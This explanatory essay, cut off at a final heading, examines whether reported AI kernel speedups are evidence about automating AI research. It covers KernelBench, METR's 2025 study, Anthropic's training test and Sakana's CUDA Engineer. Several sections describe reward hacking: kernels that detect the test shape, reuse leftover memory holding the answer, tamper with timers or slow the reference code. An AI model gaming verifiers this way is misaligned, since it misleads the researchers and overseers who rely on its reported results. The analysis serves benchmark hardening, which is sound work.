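# Reported AI kernel speedups as evidence about progress in automating AI research

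## What a kernel speedup measures and why forecasters read it

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, or several joined operations, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which most neural networks run. Training a model and using it to answer questions both involve running long sequences of kernels repeatedly. Specialist engineers have traditionally written the fastest kernels by hand. AI systems now write them too, and their developers usually report the result as a speedup, which is the running time of the original code divided by that of the new kernel. In November 2026, for example, *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026), subtitled "Self-Improving from Zero to First", reported a speedup of 4.40 over 209 problems on a public benchmark. Reported speedups for single kernels are sometimes in the hundreds.

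People who forecast AI progress follow these speedups because the companies that build AI depend on kernels. They disagree about what it would show about the automation of AI research if an AI system made a kernel fifty times faster. Some would read the speedup as direct evidence that AI systems now do part of the work of building AI. Others would suspect the measurement, because AI systems have repeatedly exploited flaws in the programs that score them. Others would accept the speedup but doubt that it does much for the pace of research. Judging between these readings takes some knowledge of what makes a kernel fast and how the speedup is measured.

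### How engineers make a kernel faster

Many researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a software library that handles kernels for them. A researcher might write one line to multiply two matrices and another to apply an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. PyTorch picks a ready-made kernel for each line and launches it on the GPU.

*Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (Horace He, 2022) splits the running time of such code into compute (the arithmetic itself), memory (moving numbers between the GPU's large, slow main memory and the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units) and overhead (everything else, including launching a kernel). The speedup an engineer can get depends on which of these takes the most time.

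If the two-line program above runs on an NVIDIA H100 chip with 16-bit matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations. At the chip's peak rate, these take at least 0.138 milliseconds, according to an estimate in *KernelBench v0.1*, a post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. Moving the three matrices through main memory once takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can compute and move data at the same time, so the minimum total time is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds.

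Getting near that floor is hard because the estimate assumes that each number moves to or from main memory only once, whereas simple code may fetch the same rows and columns thousands of times. Engineers reduce this traffic by tiling, which means loading a small block of each matrix into fast memory and doing as much work as possible with it before fetching the next. They also have to run the arithmetic on the chip's matrix units, circuits built only for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. For the A100, an older NVIDIA chip, Horace He gives peak rates of 312 trillion operations per second with the matrix units and 19.5 trillion without them. Code that doesn't use the matrix units can therefore run about sixteen times slower than necessary, so anyone who starts from such code can get a large speedup.

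The ReLU step does almost no arithmetic, but as a separate kernel it has to read the whole product from main memory and write it back, which on the same assumptions adds about 0.02 milliseconds. An engineer can avoid this extra read and write by fusing the two operations into one kernel that applies ReLU to each number before it leaves fast memory. If the multiplication already runs as fast as the hardware allows, fusion makes this program about 14 percent faster. Programs that consist mostly of data movement gain more. For example, taking the cosine of every number in a table and then the cosine of each result requires two reads and two writes with separate kernels but one of each with a fused kernel, so the fused version runs about twice as fast.

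Such savings matter because running time on GPUs costs money and electricity. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's post introducing its *KernelBench* benchmark cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone uses over half a million kilowatt-hours a day. At that scale, even a 5 percent saving is worth having. Kernels also affect which research ideas look good. A new network design that runs on unoptimised kernels may appear slower than an established design whose kernels have had years of tuning, whatever its merits. Tuning takes a long time. The *KernelBench* paper (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and engineers took two more years to adapt it to NVIDIA's next generation of chips.

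### Speedups, exploits and averages

A speedup is the running time of the reference code divided by the running time of the new code. If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 2, the speedup is 5; a value below 1 means the new kernel is slower. The reference code and its settings are the baseline, and a kernel's speedup depends on which baseline is used. *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn't Mean to Publish (Yet)* (Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang, 2025) reports an AI-written kernel that fuses three steps of an image-recognition network. It ran 2.9 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, and 1.89 times as fast as the same PyTorch code optimised by PyTorch's own compiler.

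Nobody inspects thousands of machine-written kernels by hand, so a program called a verifier checks whether each kernel gives correct output and times how fast it runs. An exploit is a way of getting a good score from the verifier without doing the intended work. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found one after asking GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for a fast ReLU kernel. The verifier tested the kernel only on numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The model's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, which passed the verifier with a speedup of 374.

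This behaviour is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score through exploits instead of doing the task. Many cases are cruder than the ReLU kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six types found during training. In one, the model calls the baseline operation it should have replaced. In others, it writes a kernel but never runs it, or runs the kernel but ignores the result. Exploits arise because a verifier checks only a small part of a kernel's behaviour. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) attributes the problem to testing kernels outside the larger system they are meant to serve.

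A benchmark has many tasks, so its overall speedup depends on the choice of average. If one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests an overall gain. The geometric mean, found by multiplying n speedups and taking the nth root, is 1, which indicates no overall change.

*JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for Google's TPU chips, lists speedups of 1.44, 4.01, 9.62, 4.04 and 3.51 for one AI method on five kernels. Their ordinary mean is 4.52 and their geometric mean is 3.79. Replacing the 1.44 with the fake ReLU result of 374 would raise the ordinary mean to 79 and the geometric mean to about 11.5. The geometric mean is the safer choice, but a single exploit among five kernels would still triple it.

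A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring failures. *JAXBench* counts a task without a correct kernel as a speedup of 1, as if the user kept the old code. A simpler method in the same comparison solved only one of the five kernels, with a speedup of 1.42, so its overall score is 1.07. It would have scored 1.42 if the benchmark had averaged only the successes.

### The original KernelBench

Much of the later work builds on KernelBench, which the Stanford group released in December 2024 and described in a paper the following February. It has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations suited to fusion. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, including AlexNet, an early image classifier, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

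Each task is a short PyTorch program that defines a module, Model, and fixes the shapes of its inputs. The AI system receives the program and writes a replacement, ModelNew, which should compute the same thing faster. It may choose which operations to rewrite and which programming language and techniques to use. The verifier then runs both modules on five sets of random inputs and accepts the replacement if the outputs agree to within a tolerance of 0.01. Scaling Intelligence Lab calls this tolerance generous and chose it to allow lower-precision arithmetic or a different algorithm. The verifier then runs each module three times to warm up, times a hundred more runs, and calculates the speedup by dividing Model's mean time by ModelNew's.

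Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five inputs were enough by testing 100 generated kernels. Fifty passed on all five inputs, and the same 50 passed on all of a hundred inputs. The kernels that gave wrong values gave them every time. Five inputs are therefore enough to catch ordinary bugs, but they don't catch something like the ReLU exploit, which passes on any number of inputs drawn from the same range.

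The benchmark's headline metric, fast_p, combines correctness and speed. It is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and its speedup exceeds a threshold p:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (number of tasks)

If the kernels for three of four tasks are correct, with speedups of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5, and the fourth is very fast but wrong, then fast_0 (the rate of correct answers) is 75 percent, fast_1 is 50 percent and fast_2 is 25 percent. An enormous speedup counts no more than one barely above the threshold, so a few extreme values cannot inflate the score as they can inflate an ordinary mean.

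In the first results, the best models of early 2025 matched PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of tasks when given one attempt at each. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, beat it on 12 percent of Level 1, 36 percent of Level 2 and 2 percent of Level 3, or 49 of 250 tasks. OpenAI's o1 did so on 10, 24 and 12 percent. For most models, more than half of the kernels either crashed or returned wrong values. When R1 had ten turns and received error messages and timing data after each, its scores rose to 43, 72 and 18 percent, or about half of all tasks.

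These figures are now out of date, because the Stanford group has since repaired flawed tasks and models have improved greatly. Zhang and colleagues found that by mid-2026, GPT-5.5 with five attempts per task wrote correct kernels for 96 to 99 percent of tasks, depending on the level, and beat a stricter PyTorch baseline on 32 to 65 percent.

One early success came on a Level 1 task that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The reference code builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and then performs an ordinary matrix multiplication. Several models wrote kernels that instead scale each row of the other matrix by one number, which gives the same result, and one of these kernels ran 13 times faster than PyTorch. This was a legitimate optimisation, but much of the speedup came from waste in the reference code that an engineer who knew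 the algebra would have avoided.

### Why forecasters watch kernels

AI developers employ skilled people to write kernels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, called this work "one concrete bottleneck in AI development" in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), but warned that its own results did not show that AI agents could automate the job.

Kernel optimization is one of the few parts of AI development that a machine can grade. The score is the ratio of two measured run times, so no panel of experts has to agree on it, and outsiders can measure it within seconds or minutes on rented hardware. By contrast, there is no automatic check on the choice of which experiment to run next, and it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Kernel speedups therefore appeal to forecasters who want to know whether AI is taking over AI research and who otherwise have to rely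 on surveys and company statements.

Automatic scoring also lets an AI system use the same verifier to search, writing thousands of candidates and keeping whatever scores best. Dumoulin ran over a thousand agents at once this way and found that the supply of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited how far the search could scale. The figure a forecaster reads is therefore often the one the system was built to raise. It can still be accurate, but it is less independent than a measurement should be.

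### Speedup, automation and the pace of progress

People can easily mistake a kernel speedup for either of two larger quantities, and this confusion causes a fair amount of the disagreement over what reported speedups mean.

A kernel speedup measures how much faster particular code runs on a particular chip. It doesn't measure how far AI has automated kernel engineering, which depends on the share of engineers' work that AI systems now do without them. Kernel engineers find out which operations slow a real system down, fit new kernels into a large body of existing code, make sure that small numerical errors do not spoil a long training run, and repeat this work when a new chip arrives. In a KernelBench task, someone has already chosen the operation, fixed the input shapes and written a correct reference. An AI system could achieve large speedups there while engineers still did most of their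 usual work. Conversely, a system that took over the whole job but only matched the speed of existing kernels would score about 1.

The progress multiplier is a broader measure still, the factor by which AI assistance raises the overall rate of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define a version for software progress, with computing power held roughly fixed. If a company with AI help gets as far in one week as it would have in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. They also guess that an AI which made coding about 100 times faster would yield a multiplier of only about 5, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and work out what the results meant. They have since published a newer model, but their guess illustrates how much less research might speed up than coding.

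Measures of AI's effect on research can differ widely even within one company, as figures for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old; some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In its risk report that August, as summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not yet twice as fast. In September, the company proposed tracking how much of its research and development AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell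 (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led about a quarter of it. These figures don't contradict one another because they measure different things, namely code volume, researcher uplift (the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output), the pace of research and the share of work that AI leads, and a kernel speedup is not a substitute for any of them.

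The broader quantities are also much harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the right GPU can rerun a published kernel, but METR needed privileged access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was accelerating research there. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

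## The view that kernel speedups show AI research being automated

Some people treat kernel speedups as the best public evidence of how far AI has automated AI research, because outsiders can check little else. They argue that a system that can try a change, measure the result and try again can probably also do other research that works the same way. They also think the published speedups may understate what AI can do, because few testers work as hard to get good results from a model as a company with money at stake would.

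### METR's 2025 study

METR made an early version of this case in February 2025, two months after the Stanford group released KernelBench. Its researchers repaired the benchmark, built a more persistent agent and remeasured how much the models of the time could speed up the code.

They first removed 45 of the 250 tasks. In some of these, every output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have been within KernelBench's tolerance. Others had outputs that hardly depended on the input. One takes the mean of a softmax, whose outputs always add up to 1. The mean is the same for any input, so a model can store the answer and skip the calculation. Because most of KernelBench's complete networks follow designs from the mid-2010s, the researchers then added 14 tasks from recent systems, including the language model DeepSeek-V3 and the video generator Hunyuan Video,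 for a total of 219.

They also discarded 18 solutions whose times they couldn't trust. Seventeen used CUDA streams, which let a GPU run several jobs at once, and the timer couldn't measure those solutions properly. The other was implausibly fast. It had apparently requested a blank block of memory, received the block where the reference code had just left the correct answer, and returned that answer.

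The agent, KernelAgent, searched for faster kernels by running eight attempts at a task in parallel. Whenever one finished, it began a new attempt from either the original code or a finished attempt, chosen based on their speedups. Most models got 300 attempts per task, but OpenAI's o1 got 40 because it cost eight times as much. The models could write in PyTorch, CUDA (NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs) or Triton (a higher-level GPU language). A task's score was the speedup of the best correct kernel, or 1 if nothing beat the original code, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the task scores.

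The original KernelBench agents, running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, scored 1.05 on this measure, even counting the best result from any of them on each task. With KernelAgent, the same three models scored 1.81. OpenAI's newer o3-mini reached 1.81 alone, and the best kernels from all the models together scored 2.01. These best kernels beat the reference by more than 5 percent on 93 percent of tasks, and the largest speedup on any task was 30, so a handful of extreme values can't account for the average.

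The optimization was cheap, with an agent using up to $35 of computing per task, compared with about $1 in the original work. METR calculated that optimizing a program with o3-mini saves money if the program will run for more than about 27 hours on an H100. At a speedup of 1.81, a 27-hour job takes about 15 hours, so the search must have cost roughly as much as 12 hours on the chip. A human kernel engineer often costs thousands of dollars per kernel, which is worth paying only for code that will run far longer. METR concluded that AI could already serve small projects that would never hire a specialist.

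### Why a weak result may reflect a weak test

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts. METR's comparison illustrates how much it matters. The average gain from the same three models rose from 5 percent to 81 percent, which METR attributes mainly to better prompts and to the scaffold (the software that lets a model run code, read the results and try again). The whole project took about four weeks of one engineer's time.

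The general argument is that a fast, correct kernel proves a model can produce one, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with a compiler, an error message or another hundred tries. A benchmark score is therefore a lower limit on ability, and it is likely to underestimate ability most where the tester used the fewest resources.

Several of the study's results fit this argument. Scores rose with the number of attempts along a smooth power law, so each doubling of attempts multiplied performance by about the same factor, and they were still rising when the search stopped. The researchers also trained GPT-4o further on 1,200 of the best kernels for the older tasks. This training closed almost all of its gap with o3-mini on the 14 new tasks, although 14 tasks are too few to be very confident in that result.

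Newer systems show the same sensitivity. On a separate kernel task that Anthropic uses in its own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190 with the standard scaffold and 427 with an experimental one. In Dumoulin's comparison of search methods for CompoundingKernel, letting a language model decide which kernel to develop next beat a hand-coded search rule on 35 of 38 problems in the same amount of time, and produced 2.4 times as many correct attempts. A fix to the way the agents restarted let them evaluate kernels at 3.6 times the previous rate, and neither change made the underlying model more capable.

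A low score on a low-effort test is therefore weak evidence that AI can't do this work, and forecasters who relied on the first KernelBench results would have been wrong within weeks. The argument is less useful for estimating how large the hidden ability is. People can also use it to excuse any disappointing result, unless someone runs the better test and finds the improvement.

### Anthropic's repeated training test

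Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* supplies the figures that supporters of this view can most easily use. The company has run the same test on each new Claude model, which receives code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The code runs on a CPU, so this is not strictly a test of GPU kernels, but finding and removing waste is much the same work. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52× in April 2026. The company estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

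The essay calls the test "a miniature version of an experimental research loop". People fix the goal and the measure of success in advance. Claude then thinks of a change, makes it, runs the code, checks how long it took and decides what to try next. Much empirical AI research follows the same loop, whatever quantity is being measured. The loop is miniature because each experiment is small and quick, and because nobody has to work out whether the goal is worth pursuing.

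Anthropic also warns readers not to take the 52-fold speedup literally. The multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and it isn't a speedup that anyone would get on a real training run. The informative comparisons are among the models and between the models and the researcher, because all of them start from the same code. The human comparison is still incomplete, because four to eight hours is the time needed to reach a fourfold speedup, and there is no figure for how far the same person would get in a month.

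In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the document on capabilities and safeguards that accompanies a new model) that earlier runs of the test had used different types of processor, which affected the training times. The company moved the test to one fixed processor and reran it for its recent models, with about 30 trials each.

| Model, oldest first | Earlier speedup | June 2026 re-run |
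|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99 | 3.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53 | 16.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.09 | 30.75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42 | 60.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77 | 50.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61 |

The earlier figure for Mythos Preview, 42.42, is a little puzzling, since Anthropic's April system card gave 51.91. The corrected figures still show a similar trend, with the speedup growing about fifteenfold in the eleven months from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, compared with seventeenfold on the essay's figures. Cheating doesn't seem to explain the growth either. Mythos Preview did find a way to move the computation into a function that the timer didn't cover, but Anthropic checked the transcripts, excluded such trials from the scores and had people review the best results by hand.

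Opus 4.8 is the exception, with an average speedup well below its predecessor's. According to Anthropic, it typically stopped after one round of further optimization and judged the result good enough, though its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The average alone would suggest that the newer model was worse at the task, but it more likely just stopped sooner. The elicitation argument applies here too, because the result depended on how long the model kept optimizing.

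After April, scores on this test nearly stopped rising. Mythos 5 scored 14 percent higher than Mythos Preview, and Claude Opus 5, in July, scored 68.54, slightly below Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had added a harder version, which starts from code that is already optimized. On that version Mythos 5 scored 8.36 and Opus 5 scored 14.19, about 70 percent higher. Since the two models nearly tied on the easier version, this gap suggests that the easier version had begun to reach its upper limit and was failing to show real differences between models. Results from only two models can't yet show a trend on the harder version.

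The series stops there because Anthropic did not run its automated research tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, as recent models had already passed the highest human results on many of them. Anthropic had also stopped giving such scores much weight when judging whether its models could automate research. For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the best comparable evidence is an outside assessment by METR (2026), which judged the model a substantial step above an earlier Claude model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong result in a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a challenge to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

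### Results against strong competitors

A sceptic can object that the starting code was slow in both METR's tasks and Anthropic's easy test. Results from contests and production kernels partly answer this objection, because there the AI competes with people who were trying to write fast code.

In May 2026 MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, announced the results of a contest in which teams used AI agents to write kernels for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The contest drew 245 submissions. In *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that their University of Washington team won three awards. They say coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote all of the team's kernel code, and no team member edited it.

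The contest had two modes, and in the agent-assisted mode people could guide the agents. The team's agents first wrote a correct kernel in Triton, translated it to CUDA, then ran a profiler (a program that shows where a kernel loses time) and worked on the slow parts. Team members suggested what to try next, usually in a single sentence, such as a reminder to use the chip's matrix units. In the full-agent mode, the agent had to set its own strategy as well. The team came first in the full-agent mode and second in the agent-assisted mode on kernels for gated delta-rule attention, an alternative to the usual Transformer attention that needs less computation. It also came third in the full-agent mode on sparse attention kernels.

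The contest page, *MLSys 2026 Competition*, lists among the baselines production kernels from FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models. People had already tuned these kernels for use. The organizers also ran the official timings on dedicated machines, because they couldn't fix the chip's clock speed on rented cloud machines. A team could hardly have inflated its own result under these conditions. The awards are still weaker evidence than they may sound, because every team used agents. First place shows only that this team's agents beat other teams' agents at working alone, not that they beat the best kernel engineers.

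Google has published a more direct comparison with human work, using MaxKernel, its system for writing kernels for its TPU chips. Voss (2026) reports in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* that the system achieved a geometric mean speedup of 2.32 over human-written baselines on eight production kernels. On the 50 tasks of JAXBench, the speedup was 1.58. The speedup was larger on the production code, even though one would expect that code to contain less waste. However, eight kernels are a small sample, and Google chose them.

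Kamahori and colleagues see kernels as one part of a larger job. Another of their systems, VibeServe, uses agents to write all the software that serves a language model to users, including the parts that schedule requests and manage memory. In six case studies, this software matched two established serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, on a mainstream setup and ran 1.69 to 6.27 times as fast on less common ones. If these results hold up, agents can already do some of the engineering around kernels that KernelBench tasks leave out.

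### From kernels to research

Some companies now present kernel results as part of a broader claim about automated research. One of them, Recursive, announced its first results on a kernel benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, together with two tests of training small language models, NanoChat and NanoGPT. SOL-ExecBench, on which CompoundingKernel later took first place, uses a more demanding scale than plain speedup. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches an optimized PyTorch baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit, the shortest time the chip's peak rates allow. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, Recursive averaged 0.754 over 235 kernels, and its system reused what it learned on one kernel when working on others.

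The three results together make a better argument than any one of them would alone. Tuning a kernel means finding a faster way to perform a fixed calculation. Speeding up training can also involve changing the calculation, for example by altering how the model learns from its errors, which is closer to what AI researchers do. A system that succeeds at both has skills beyond GPU programming. But BestHub also reports attempts at reward hacking on all three benchmarks, which Recursive countered with increasingly strict automatic checks.

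Prime Intellect, a company that works on open AI development, has run the largest public experiment of this kind that it knows of. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the experiment, in which 18 models worked alone on a NanoGPT speedrun. There were 153 runs, each using eight NVIDIA H200 chips for up to eight days. The company's staff ran the experiment because they thought convincing tests of autonomous research were still missing. They were not strongly convinced that methods found in such a speedrun would work at larger scale or be used to train real models.

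Some evidence suggests that the loop also works when the goal isn't speed. In an experiment described by Anthropic, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor (0 percent) and the strong model trained on correct answers (100 percent). Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

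### What the view assumes

All of this evidence depends on the kernels doing what they are supposed to do. METR's agent made 300 attempts on each of 219 tasks for most models, or 65,700 attempts per model. People can inspect the winning kernels, as METR and Anthropic did, but supporters still have to assume that the verifier catches nearly all the cheats, including new ones.

They also have to assume that the reference code is representative of what an engineer would otherwise have used. The harder version of Anthropic's training test shows how much the choice of reference code affects the measured speedup. The same model, Mythos 5, achieved a speedup of 69.61 times over the original code and 8.36 times over the optimized code. And a kernel is only useful if it stays correct and fast with other inputs, on the chips that a company uses, and inside a much larger program.

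Treating a rise in speedups as evidence of better models assumes that testers' search effort stayed about the same. If better scaffolds and more attempts can raise the same three models' speedup from 1.05 to 1.81, a rise from one year to the next may partly reflect greater search effort. The elicitation argument therefore weakens its own supporters' case from trends. Anthropic's series is stronger than most on this point because the task stayed the same, but different groups' results are hard to compare unless they report their search effort.

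The largest assumption is that being good at this loop means being good at research, and that more of this skill makes research faster. In support, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, a system that excels at these steps can do much of the work even with mediocre judgement about what to try. In some cases, AI-written kernels have also been used in AI development. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent sped up a kernel used to train Gemini models.

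It is still unclear how mediocre that judgement is. The company's researchers took 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had gone down a wrong path, and asked various models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. For 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

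## The view that many reported speedups come from tricked checkers

Many people who build kernel benchmarks doubt that verifiers catch nearly all cheats. They think a very large speedup is more likely to come from a flaw in the verifier than from an excellent kernel, because such flaws are common and a system that searches for high scores tends to find them.

When a system tries many candidate kernels, even rare exploits matter. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred exploits a flaw and shows a false speedup of 100. If the system tries 300 independent candidates per task, the number METR's agent tried for most models, it has a 95 percent chance of producing at least one such kernel. It will then keep that kernel, because a legitimate one rarely scores as high. If the verifier catches 95 percent of the exploits, the chance that at least one gets through is still about 14 percent per task.

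### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The best-known example comes from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup that announced the AI CUDA Engineer in February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translated PyTorch code into CUDA and then improved it by evolutionary search. In each round, language models received up to five earlier kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest, and proposed four new ones. The verifier tested and timed these, and those that passed could serve as examples in later rounds. Each kernel cost about $15 in model fees. The team ran the system on all 250 KernelBench tasks and published about 30,000 kernels, about 17,000 of which had passed the verifier.

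Sakana said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The project page by Lange and colleagues listed peak speedups of 381 times for instance normalization, which rescales the values within each example, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times, so the largest speedup was about 280 times the median. Over the 186 tasks on which the system at least matched PyTorch, the median was 1.52 times.

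Outsiders soon reran the published kernels. One user of the social network X found that a kernel claimed to be about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about three times slower, so the claimed speedup was too high by a factor of roughly 450.

The same flaw explained the implausibly fast kernel that METR had discarded. A new kernel could receive memory that still held the reference code's answer, so it could skip some or all of its own work and still pass the correctness check.

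Sakana had some warning of this. Halfacree's original article mentions that the company had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing answers from an earlier PyTorch run. METR had also published its study earlier that month. Lange and colleagues knew of it but kept the tasks METR had removed, so they could compare their results with the original benchmark's. They checked their top kernels for accuracy and obvious exploits, but these checks evidently weren't enough.

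By 24 February, the company had admitted that its system had found a memory exploit that let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologized and promised to revise the paper. A later version of the paper credits an X user called main_horse with helping find the problem and says that it affected "a small percentage of cases". Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* relays a Nikkei Asia report in which the company's chief executive put the real gain closer to 10 to 100 percent. That means speedups of 1.1 to 2, a range that includes the original median of 1.34, so the typical result remained roughly believable even though the highest ones did not.

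Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported the exploit but still treated the project as an example of AI optimizing AI. A typical gain of a third would be useful, but it would hardly have attracted as much attention as a hundredfold gain.

### The same team's stricter benchmark

In September 2025, much of the same team published a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran a newer version of their system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they left out tasks they considered contaminated. Some of the false speedups on those tasks were between 50x and 120x.

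One kernel's speedup of about 124x came from a flaw in the task. The task's network applied a softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, so the earlier layers had no effect on the answer. The kernel used the constant instead of doing the long calculation, and its output was correct for every input.

Critics can fairly say that over half of the average speedup disappeared under scrutiny, but some of the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 was due to wasteful reference code rather than a tricked verifier. The team listed 88 of the 200 tasks as contaminated, about 60 of them only because a language model judged the reference code inefficient or redundant. One of these is the diagonal-matrix task, on which the new kernel ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch by using the same legitimate shortcut that earlier models had found.

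The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input shapes and sets of starting weights, and times it in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a model's weights. On it, the team's system reached speedups of up to 2.5 times on forward passes and smaller ones on backward passes. These are far below the 381 times reported in February, but the tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable.

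Other researchers now screen Sakana's published kernels before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own system with Sakana's archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel and rejected it if a review found that it gamed the test or used only PyTorch. They then tried the next fastest, and so on until they accepted one or ran out.

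### What the exploits falsify

A reported speedup depends on a correctness check, two measured times, and the assumption that both programs do the same calculation to about the same accuracy. Exploits can undermine any of these, and some distort the result far more than others.

In some exploits, the kernel does little or no work but still passes the output check. Sakana's leftover-memory kernels are one example. Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common cheats on KernelBench. Such a kernel takes little more time than its launch requires, so the speedup depends mostly on how slow the reference code is and can easily reach the hundreds.

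Other exploits interfere with the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents replaced the timing functions or moved work to places where the timer did not record it. Such a kernel may do all of its work and return the right answer, so better correctness tests won't catch it. The false speedup has no upper limit, and an agent can also raise it by slowing down the reference code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberate attack on KernelBench in which a model did this and obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

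A verifier times the same calculation many times, so a kernel can avoid most of the computation by doing it once, storing the answer, and returning a copy during the timed runs. The verifier then measures the speed of copying. For the matrix multiplication described earlier, the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds on an H100, while copying the finished product takes about 0.02 milliseconds. Returning a stored answer would therefore look about seven times as fast as a perfect kernel, and the speedup over ordinary code would look even larger.

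**Numerical precision.** A kernel can also gain speed at the expense of accuracy by calculating with 16-bit numbers when the task calls for 32-bit ones, then converting the result back at the end. Halving the size of each number at most halves the time spent moving data, though programs dominated by arithmetic can gain more by using the chip's matrix units. These speedups are often too small for a reader to distinguish from ordinary good engineering by size alone.

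Some cheats hardly affect the speedup. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes six types of cheat. In one, the model's code calls the baseline operation directly, and in another, it adds a kernel that only copies the baseline's output. Both normally give a speedup of about 1, but they inflate the number of tasks that the model appears to solve, which matters to someone who wants to know whether AI can do a kernel engineer's job.

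### How often AI systems cheat

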